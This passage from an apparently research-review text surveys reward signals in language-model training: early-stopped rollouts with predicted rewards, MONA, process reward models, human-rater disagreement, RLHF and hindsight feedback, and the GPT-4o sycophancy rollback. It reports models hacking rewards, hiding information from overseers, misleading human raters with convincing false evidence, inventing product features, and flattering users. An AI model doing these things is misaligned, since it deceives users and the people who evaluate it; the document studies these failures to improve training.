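Timing explains much of the saving in tokens. The average attempt had 37.3 turns under CER and 60.2 under TMax, a reduction of 38%. CER also discarded 9.9% of groups for lack of a usable difference, whereas TMax discarded 34.3% because every attempt had the same result. If each turn used the same number of tokens, shorter attempts and fewer discarded groups would together save about 55%, close to the measured figure. The saving from discarding fewer groups comes from graded scores, which could also distinguish finished attempts.

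Among 21,938 pairs in which one attempt passed the tests and the other failed, the rubric ranked the passing attempt higher only 60.9% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be rubric errors, and others may come from attempts that started well but ended badly. The policy still improved on the tests, which is possible if the rubric errors are too scattered for it to exploit. A longer run would give it more opportunity to exploit them.

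### Stopping when the outcome looks certain

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) stop an attempt only when a predictor called Precog-RM gives a confident forecast. The predictor first needs finished attempts at the same task, including both successes and failures. It converts each attempt's actions and results into a list of numbers, then averages the successes into one reference point and the failures into another. After every turn of a new attempt, it measures the distance from the attempt so far to each point.

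If the distances are 1 from success and 3 from failure, the forecast probability of success is e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−3)), or 88%. Suppose the confidence threshold is 80%. The controller then does one of three things:

- If the forecast rises above 80%, it stops the attempt and assigns a reward of 1.
- If the forecast falls below 20%, it stops the attempt and assigns a reward of 0.
- If the forecast never crosses either limit, the attempt runs to its end and receives its true reward.

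GRPO then calculates advantages as usual, without distinguishing predicted results from real ones.

Before using the controller in training, Gill and colleagues tested its forecasts on new tasks. On Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service, the controller stopped 69% of attempts with an 80% threshold and forecast 74% of those correctly. About 18% of all attempts would therefore have received the wrong reward. With a 90% threshold, its accuracy rose to 84%, but it stopped only 45% of attempts.

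Forecast accuracy also depended on the task. On AgentClinic, a test of medical agents, forecasts were near chance at every threshold. The controller stopped only 25% of attempts at the 80% threshold. Abstaining limited the harm from inaccurate forecasts but also kept the potential savings small.

Gill and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the retail part of Tau2-Bench, with groups of 16 attempts and three runs per setting. In some settings the predictor's examples came from attempts completed during the run, while in others it started with examples collected beforehand from a larger model. A setting could also require four attempts per group to run to completion. The table shows three of the six settings.

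| Predictor's examples | Threshold | Attempts per group that had to finish | Compute saved | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | | All 16 | | 35.0% |
| Current run | 80% | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Larger model | 80% | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Larger model | 70% | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The untrained policy solved 20.8% of the tasks, so the run that saved 47.3% kept 78% of the usual improvement. Gill and colleagues call its performance comparable to the baseline because the difference is less than one standard deviation. This is weak evidence of comparable performance, because there were only three runs on each side and a standard 95% interval for the difference extends from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5.

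All runs had the same number of training steps, so the table also doesn't show which method would give the better policy for equal compute. Gholipour and colleagues recommend measuring the resources needed to reach a given level of quality. By that standard, a method that uses half the compute but produces a worse policy isn't necessarily more efficient, because ordinary GRPO might have reached that policy's quality in fewer steps.

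### Slow starts and late corrections

A predicted reward can bias training even if the forecasts are right on average. Attempts with an 85% chance of success receive a reward of 1 and those with a 15% chance receive 0, so the rewards differ by 1 although the expected rewards differ by only 0.7. Using the forecast probability as the reward would avoid this exaggeration. When a time limit interrupts an attempt, a similar remedy in ordinary reinforcement learning is to add a critic's estimate of the remaining reward. Gill and colleagues cite work from 2018 showing that treating a time limit as a real ending can bias learning.

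The predictor's errors are more serious when they consistently affect a particular way of working. Suppose quick attempts at a task succeed half the time, while careful attempts succeed 70% of the time but spend their first turns gathering information. The predictor was trained on few careful attempts, so it wrongly predicts failure from their slow start and stops them with a reward of 0. If quick attempts receive accurate rewards on average, their average reward is 0.5 and that of careful attempts is 0, so training favors the quick attempts even though they succeed less often.

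Letting a quarter of attempts finish, as in the setting with four completed attempts per group, would raise the careful attempts' average reward to 0.25 × 0.7, or 0.175. Training would still favor the quick attempts unless more than 71% of the careful ones finished, which would bring their average above 0.5. The finished attempts would at least provide examples for correcting the predictor. If every careful attempt is stopped early, their true success rate never appears in the data, and the error can persist until the policy no longer produces careful attempts.

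Stopping an agent early can also keep training from reinforcing late corrections. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at turn 10 that it would notice and correct at turn 20. If the controller stops it at turn 12 with a reward of 0, training discourages the mistake but can't reinforce the correction, because the agent never wrote it. Training on final results can reinforce such corrections. Gholipour and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 learned self-reflection and changes of strategy from final rewards alone.

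With CER, the bias depends on the rubric. A criterion can reward an agent for recovering from a bad idea before turn 40, but nothing rewards a later recovery. Yao and colleagues found that their agents often corrected small missteps but rarely abandoned a wrong explanation of the bug. This makes early forecasts more reliable for those agents, but CER would give a policy little incentive to learn to abandon a wrong explanation after turn 40, which might be the more valuable skill. In the final tests, the agents worked past turn 40 and still solved more issues than TMax's, so any loss in later turns was smaller than the gain from better starts.

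### Withholding later rewards

CER and Precog-RM use early scores in place of the final result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses them to keep later results from influencing earlier steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The approval is non-myopic because an evaluator judges how useful a step is likely to be for the future, but training is myopic and optimizes each step only for its own score and any immediate reward.

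For example, a model might first write tests for a program and then write the program, with its second reward depending on whether the program passes those tests.

| First step | Evaluator's score for the tests | Later reward for the program | Credit under ordinary RL | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors weak tests because they make the second reward easier to earn. MONA doesn't count that reward toward the first step, so it favors thorough tests. The evaluator only has to prefer good tests to bad ones, even if it doesn't recognize the two-step scheme. But it must not use the program's eventual success as evidence, because the second reward would then indirectly affect the first step.

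Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. One was a programming task of this kind. In another, a model summarized loan applications and then made decisions from its summaries. The rewards reflected a bias based on nationality, so the model could earn more reward by hiding information about nationality in the summary. The third was a grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could block a camera with a box and collect rewards for pushing more. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning found the multi-step exploits, while agents trained with MONA avoided them without any extra information.

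These results depend on timing more strongly than CER's do, because both training methods could use the same judgments and differed in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier step. But MONA doesn't protect against exploits within a single step. In the language-model tasks, one step is a whole response, so a policy can still learn to write a response that the evaluator overrates.

The restriction also prevents a policy trained with MONA from learning a good plan from its eventual success if the evaluator undervalues the early steps. In the grid world, the agent must walk toward a box before it can push one, so the evaluator has to give credit for walking there, which ordinary reinforcement learning would do using later rewards. MONA's policies earned less of the measurable reward than policies that used the exploits. That was desirable in these tests, but the same restriction could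 lower true performance on tasks where an unfamiliar plan is legitimate. Small tasks designed around known exploits can't show how often that would happen.

### When the policy optimizes the step scores

Summing step scores rewards padding, so in *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed PURE, which uses the lowest step score instead. For example, if the third step of a five-step solution contains a mistake and scores lowest, PURE uses that step's score.

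| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum from this step onward | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimum from this step onward | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the policy adds a trivial opening step with a score of 0.95, the total rises from 3.7 to 4.65, but the minimum stays at 0.2. The sum also gives the faulty third step more credit than the sound fourth step because more steps follow it. A baseline can correct for a step's position, but it doesn't remove the incentive to add steps. The minimum, however, lowers the credit of the two sound steps before the mistake. It also requires the scores of later steps, so PURE can calculate it only after the response is finished.

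Cheng and colleagues reported that training on the sum of a response's step scores collapsed almost immediately. Training on the lowest step score matched the performance of training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. Their best policy also used checked answers for a tenth of the problems. Without any checked answers, the policy eventually learned other exploits, such as giving responses with only one step or none. Using the lowest score encourages responses with few steps because each additional step is another chance to receive a low score.

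A process reward model can also fail when it gives only one score per response. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Agrawal and colleagues used such a model to reward finished solutions. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16% while the reward model's scores rose. Neither scoring unfinished responses nor summing step scores can explain this failure, because the policy exploited a single score for each complete response.

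A policy may exploit an evaluator through the wording of its solutions. In another experiment in their survey, a policy gained reward under a process reward model, but 43% of the gain disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses. More frequent scores from such an evaluator would give the policy more chances to gain reward through wording. Checking some of the final answers, as Cheng and colleagues did, provides a reward that the policy can't get through good wording alone.

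### Evaluators that fall behind the policy

Prefix scores can become outdated as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the PRIME experiments, a process reward model trained before reinforcement learning became less accurate during the run. PRIME therefore keeps updating its evaluator on new responses with checked answers.

Yao and colleagues found a larger problem when they tested an existing critic on coding attempts by two other models. The critic had been trained to predict success from unfinished attempts. When it was used to choose among eight attempts, results ranged from 1.1 points below random choice to 1.8 points above it, depending on the model and cutoff. They attribute this weakness to differences in the policy and in the software the agent works through. The test involved selection rather than training, but training creates a similar mismatch whenever the policy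 moves far enough from the one that produced the critic's data.

Precog-RM adapts by comparing each attempt with examples from the same task, and its forecasts carried over fairly well to policies it hadn't seen in training. Predictors trained on a single policy's attempts ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 80% of the time for other policies, compared with about 86% for the policy they were trained on. But on an unfamiliar benchmark, the trained predictor did no better than an untrained version.

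CER's rubrics ranked 72.9% of pairs correctly on held-out earlier attempts but only 60.9% during training. Yao and colleagues caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable, though they name the changing policy as one likely reason for the difference. Updating the rubrics, like updating PRIME's evaluator or Precog-RM's examples, would require finished attempts with known results. Early stopping saves computation partly by producing fewer finished attempts, so a developer who stops more attempts early has less evidence for keeping the evaluator accurate.

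## Studies of people as evaluators

Developers rely on people's judgments when no program can check a result, and a reward model trained on those judgments also learns the errors in them. These errors depend on what raters can see, how much time they have, and whether they judge the result before or after its consequences appear.

### How often raters agree

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers may be unusually high, because OpenAI chose them partly for agreement with its own researchers, who also answered the labelers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

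Experts can disagree about the quality of a response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists evaluated 360 responses by four language models to invented messages about mental health. After practicing with the rubric together for 90 minutes, they independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about responses on ADHD (0.46 points).

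These figures don't directly show how often raters would agree on which of two responses is better. On whether a response made the AI's limits clear, the strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of responses, while the most lenient gave scores from 3 to 5. A constant difference in strictness lowers the intraclass correlation, but it cancels when each rater compares two responses. It can also explain why Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was negative for this quality. Jafari and colleagues attribute the negative value to some raters scoring high where others scored low, but alpha would also be negative if one rater always gave 2 and another always gave 4, even though they never ranked two responses in opposite orders. Asking raters to compare responses would remove this disagreement from the data without resolving it, because the strict psychiatrist's scores would tie on at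 least 85% of pairs.

People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated or nearly repeated items in two public datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of closely matched pairs. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The PluriHarms figure covers 100 raters but only three pairs of prompts, so it may not hold for other prompts.

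### The highest accuracy a reward model can show

Disagreement among people limits how well any reward model can predict individual choices. Frick and colleagues, for example, test reward models against single votes from Chatbot Arena, after removing ties. Even an evaluator that always picked the more popular response would be wrong whenever the vote came from the minority.

Let m be the share of raters who prefer the more popular response in a pair. An evaluator that always picks the more popular response matches a random rater's vote with probability m, while two random raters agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If m is the same for every pair, the InstructGPT agreement rate of 72.6% implies that m is 83.6%, so a reward model could predict a single rater's vote with at most 83.6% accuracy.

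But the same agreement rate could come from raters who are unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The highest possible accuracy would then be only 72.6%. Every other mixture falls between these two cases, so for an average agreement rate of a,

a ≤ highest possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

InstructGPT's reward models had 72.4% accuracy on the labelers in their training data. They may therefore have been at the limit already, or about 11 points below it. The calculation assumes that raters vote independently and that the reward model has no information about who is voting. A model with such information could exceed the limit if people's preferences differ in stable ways.

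Collecting more votes per pair would help distinguish the two cases. With five votes per pair, the highest possible accuracy against the majority would rise to 97% in the first case but stay at 72.6% in the second, because more votes cannot produce a meaningful majority when people are evenly split on a pair.

### Mistakes and differences in values

A reward model trained on pooled votes can't distinguish raters' mistakes from differences in what they want. Suppose 60% of votes favor a short answer over a detailed one. This could happen because everyone slightly prefers the short answer and sometimes picks the other by accident, or because 40% of people always want more detail. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry loss leads to the same score gap of 0.41. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, training to the optimum would then multiply the odds of the short answer by about 3,300. That helps everyone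 if the minority votes were mistakes, but if they reflect stable preferences, 40% of users almost never get the answer they want.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can select one acceptable response and train the policy away from the others. It also notes that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording or different interpretations of the task, not only from conflicting values.

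Asking the same person again helps separate these causes. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater scored identical responses at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", in which the rater probably had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Four looked like misunderstandings or careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These numbers describe only inconsistent ratings, and the classification depends on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave raters anything to have a preference about.

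Interviews can reveal that raters consistently use different definitions of a word such as "helpful", which repeated ratings can't. Of the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, one looked mainly for responses that could hurt someone, and another for responses that would lead a person to seek help. The third stressed cultural context and gave high marks for clear limits only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds. A more precise rubric could make all three apply the same rule, but someone would still have to choose the rule.

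Removing inconsistent raters can also change the standard. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with more permissive judgments. The scale may explain part of this association, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

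### Errors that raters share

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out over many votes, but a bias that most raters share remains in the average. A policy can learn to exploit that bias, as policies exploited consistent errors in the training experiments.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people in Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing against reward models trained on such preferences sometimes made responses less truthful. The tendency to agree with users, called sycophancy, also appeared in a 2025 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

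Raters may also favor long or confident answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists both biases among the common sources of error in preference data. Some people prefer longer answers because they want more detail, but favoring length is a mistake when raters treat it as a sign of correctness. Frick and colleagues' benchmark includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name indicates, selects responses by length. It picked the correct response in 46% of pairs on average, slightly worse than guessing, and in 31% of pairs on Python problems. A hurried rater who relied on length would do no better.

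The textbook recommends fact-checking and expert labels for confident but wrong answers, since both give the rater more information. Adding raters with the same limited information would only measure their shared bias more precisely.

### Approval and correctness after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to detect. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it tried to solve a difficult programming problem. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then asked people to judge responses to 250 problems per task without telling them which version of the model had written each response.

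Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong responses approved, before and after RLHF |
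|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the model's outputs were correct in any setting. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, and in the first setting raters did worse than if they had guessed. Raters were no less careful after RLHF, since the readers used their full three minutes for both versions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing false evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed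 every test the students wrote.

The programming ratings also contain evidence of shared error. Raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with actual correctness. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between raters would have been about 0.49², or 0.24. The students were evidently missing the same faults, so a majority vote would have missed many of them too. In a pilot study, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and Wen and colleagues designed the training reward to imitate this. The policy therefore learned to pass the kind of test that its raters would later use.

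*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original code, including some that cut off the model's input. A policy that can't read the relevant part of a passage can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the setting with the Chatbot Arena reward model. There, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and making the set-up slightly more realistic stopped the reward hacking. With the bugs also fixed, RLHF appeared to greatly improve correctness.

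They didn't re-run the other two settings, though they report that the programming experiment also cut off about 35% of its prompts. They don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original ratings still show that training can produce responses that deceive careful people working under a time limit, but are weak evidence that this happens when the policy has the information it needs to answer correctly.

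### Feedback while the agent acts

Wen and colleagues' raters judged finished work, but in earlier research people gave feedback to game-playing agents during play. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a framework in which a person watches an agent and gives it positive or negative signals. The agent learns to predict these signals and chooses the action with the highest prediction. In the Tetris experiments, people practiced for about 10 minutes and then trained an agent for about 15. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reports that agents cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game, learning about ten times as fast as the best agents without a human trainer.

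By the time a trainer reacts to an action, the agent may have started another. TAMER therefore divides each signal among recent actions using a probability distribution over the delay, as *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. If each action lasts 0.2 seconds and the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the action in the last 0.2 seconds before the signal gets no credit, and each of the three before it gets a third.

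The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes TAMER's agent as myopic because it considers only the next signal, not the sum of future ones. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) points out that people already consider long-term effects when they judge an action, which is why a myopic agent can work. For example, a person training an agent to play Tetris can disapprove of a gap as soon as a move creates it, long before it causes trouble. Summing such signals would count future effects more than once, as summing Q-values would. In MONA, too, the evaluator judges long-term effects and the learner considers only the next signal.

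The method therefore depends on the trainer's foresight. If a trainer misjudges where a move will lead, the agent has no later result to correct the mistake. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone went on to study agents that learn first from a trainer and then from the task's own reward.

### Feedback after the consequences

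Foresight is harder when the person can't see the facts that determine the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with shopping advice. In their simulated shop, a customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table with each product's price and eight features, but the customer can't see the features and has to ask about them.

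Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who either bought a product or left, then compared the service of two shops. In RLHF, it made this comparison right after the conversation and the decision. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it was first told what happened next. With partial hindsight, it was told whether the product it bought met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, it received the full information. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons and fine-tuned smaller Llama models with PPO or DPO.

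They measured true utility separately. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one gave a utility of 0.77.

After PPO on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. At least 71% of customers must have bought an unsuitable product, and customers on average would have been better off buying nothing. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. DPO on immediate feedback did less harm than PPO, with a utility of −0.51. In one published conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest one with 8K resolution, although the table didn't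 specify its resolution.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the chatbot can influence. A customer who immediately rates the advice has to predict how well the product will work, and the chatbot can raise the rating by making that prediction too optimistic. If a simulator generates the outcome without seeing the conversation, the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. The simulator can be imperfect, since utility after PPO was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes. But it needs an independent source of facts, which the shop's product table provides and many real conversations lack.

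The researchers then recruited 200 people online to test two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Each person was given one of ten shopping scenarios and talked to one of the chatbots, which gave prepared answers. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
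|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The later differences were large and statistically significant, but the first ratings were almost equal. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a participant's first rating had no significant correlation with the utility of the purchase. People couldn't tell from the conversation which advice was bad. However, they rated the misleading chatbot almost no higher, whereas the simulated customers had strongly favored misleading advice. Immediate feedback from real people might therefore push a chatbot toward false claims less strongly than the simulated feedback did.

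In a separate check, the majority choice of 30 people matched the simulated customer's preference in all ten scenarios. With ten scenarios, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true matching rate goes as low as about 69%. The participants weren't spending their own money on products they needed, so their regret may differ from real customers' regret.

Hindsight corrects only the errors it reveals. In another published example, two dishwashers, priced at $950 and $770, had the adjustable racks the customer needed. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, which the customer bought. Learning that it had adjustable racks wouldn't have revealed the cheaper one.

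### Locating the cause and seeing the effect

TAMER argues for early feedback and RLHS for late feedback because they address different problems. A Tetris trainer can see the whole board, so the main difficulty is working out which action the feedback is for, and a quick response narrows the possibilities. In RLHS, the main difficulty is learning what the advice led to, because the shopper can't see the product's features. But a rating given after the outcome is known applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't identify the false sentence, and it may partly reflect the shopper's own misreading.

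A developer could combine the two by showing raters the outcome and asking them to mark the sentence that caused it, which would make the feedback late but still specific. This would cost more than a single rating, and some outcomes take too long to observe. Jafari and colleagues note that the effects of mental health advice can take months or years to appear. The third psychiatrist in their study pointed out that raters don't know what users will do next or whom they might consult. Seeing outcomes could settle disagreements about how a response affects people, but not about which outcomes matter most.

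Neither experiment had people judge text while a model was writing it. TAMER's way of handling delay would be less precise for text. The fastest and slowest reactions in the earlier example were 0.6 seconds apart, and a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 30 tokens in that time. Readers may also change their minds about one sentence after reading the next. To measure how much waiting improves judgments, researchers could randomly assign raters to judge the same responses halfway through, at the end, or after seeing the consequences, then compare each group's judgments with the actual outcomes.

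## What developers report from production training

Most of the experiments so far used small models, short runs or prepared conversations. Developers' reports cover full-scale training of models that many people later used. But a developer rarely trains a flagship model twice to test one evaluator, so readers usually can't check its explanation of a result against a run in which only the evaluator changed. Developers also decide what to disclose. They have to explain a failure that users noticed, but may never mention one they caught before release.

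### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was clearly more sycophantic than the previous one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

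OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, based on criteria such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users can't rate every response the policy generates during training, so OpenAI presumably used a model to predict their reactions, though it doesn't describe one.

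The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't explain what the primary signal measured or how much influence it lost.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can have this effect in combination. Suppose the existing signals score a frank reply 0.05 above a flattering one, and each of two changes moves the gap by 0.03 in favor of flattery. With either change alone, the frank reply still scores higher. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.01, and training starts to reinforce it. Under GRPO, even that tiny lead could produce a large update. (OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm it used.)

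The thumbs signal is a plausible cause because user feedback, like paid raters' choices, can favor agreeable responses. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the signal. It also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong," he wrote in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. The two views are partly compatible, because a thumbs-down often points to a specific failure, while a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right or only that it was pleasant to read.

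### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

It also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was also the basis of the new reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, a policy that learns to flatter will raise both its reward and its A/B results, so the tests couldn't check the reward independently. Controlled experiments have the same weakness when the model that supplies the "true" reward shares the training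 evaluator's errors.

The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some felt that its behavior was slightly off, though they were more concerned with tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update, but later called this the wrong decision.

In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user who rates a reply right away hasn't yet acted on its advice. The shopping experiments with delayed feedback suggest that later ratings would catch some bad advice, but OpenAI didn't report collecting later ratings. They might do little against flattery that a user continues to enjoy.

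Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavior problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, block a launch on the basis of testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let users who wanted to give feedback try models before release. These promises concern the decision to release a model, and the company didn't disclose whether it had removed the thumbs signal from later training or changed its weight.

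### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for simple rewards

A few months earlier, DeepSeek had chosen to keep learned evaluators out of most of its reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experimental model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct results and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program checked correctness by comparing math answers with a reference or running code against tests.

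DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models on these tasks because it had found that a policy could exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take extra computation and complicate the process. A fixed program can also have exploitable flaws, but it doesn't need retraining each time the policy's output changes.

Its objections to process reward models were more specific:

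- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models were not good enough, and labels from people were too slow to collect at scale.
- A policy can exploit a process reward model, as the smaller experiments also found, so the model needs repeated retraining.

DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the computational overhead. It based this judgment on engineering experience and reported no direct comparison at R1's scale. In its earlier and smaller DeepSeekMath experiments, GRPO had done better with step scores than with a single score per response, so the later decision doesn't show that step scores are uninformative.

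DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety on general requests, such as help with writing, because a program cannot check the answers. It applied these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, explaining that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. It also published a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. Shortening this training limits how far the policy can move toward an evaluator's mistakes, but also how much it can learn from the evaluator's correct judgments.

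### Evaluators in later technical reports

Four reports from later in 2025 describe a more varied set of evaluators. *Qwen3 Technical Report* comes from Alibaba's Qwen team and *Kimi K2* from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Olmo 3* comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data and code. DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-V3.2* in December.

| Report | Automatic checkers | Language-model judges | Learned preference scores |
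|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Math, code, instructions and format | Tasks with a reference answer | Open-ended tasks |
| Kimi K2 | Math, logic, code and checkable instructions | Open-ended tasks, with rubrics | None in this stage, though preference data helped prepare the judge |
| Olmo 3 | Math, code and checkable instructions | Chat, with or without a reference answer | None in this stage, which follows a round of DPO |
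| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reasoning and agent tasks | General tasks, with a rubric for each prompt | None described |

All four use programs to check results wherever possible. The main change since R1 is in open-ended tasks, where three of the four replaced a scalar preference model with a language model that applies instructions or written criteria. A developer can read and revise a rubric much more easily than preferences stored in a network's parameters, but someone has to anticipate what the rubric should reward or forbid.

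Kimi K2 judged pairs of its own responses against a rubric, and Moonshot continued training it as a judge on tasks with checkable answers so that its judgments would improve along with its responses. Some of the rubric's rules target known exploits. For example, a response may not open by praising the user or the question, and may not explain why it is a good response. The ban on opening praise would catch the crudest flattery, but not a response that agrees with a user's mistaken plan. Moonshot acknowledged that its criteria might still favor confident answers to ambiguous questions.

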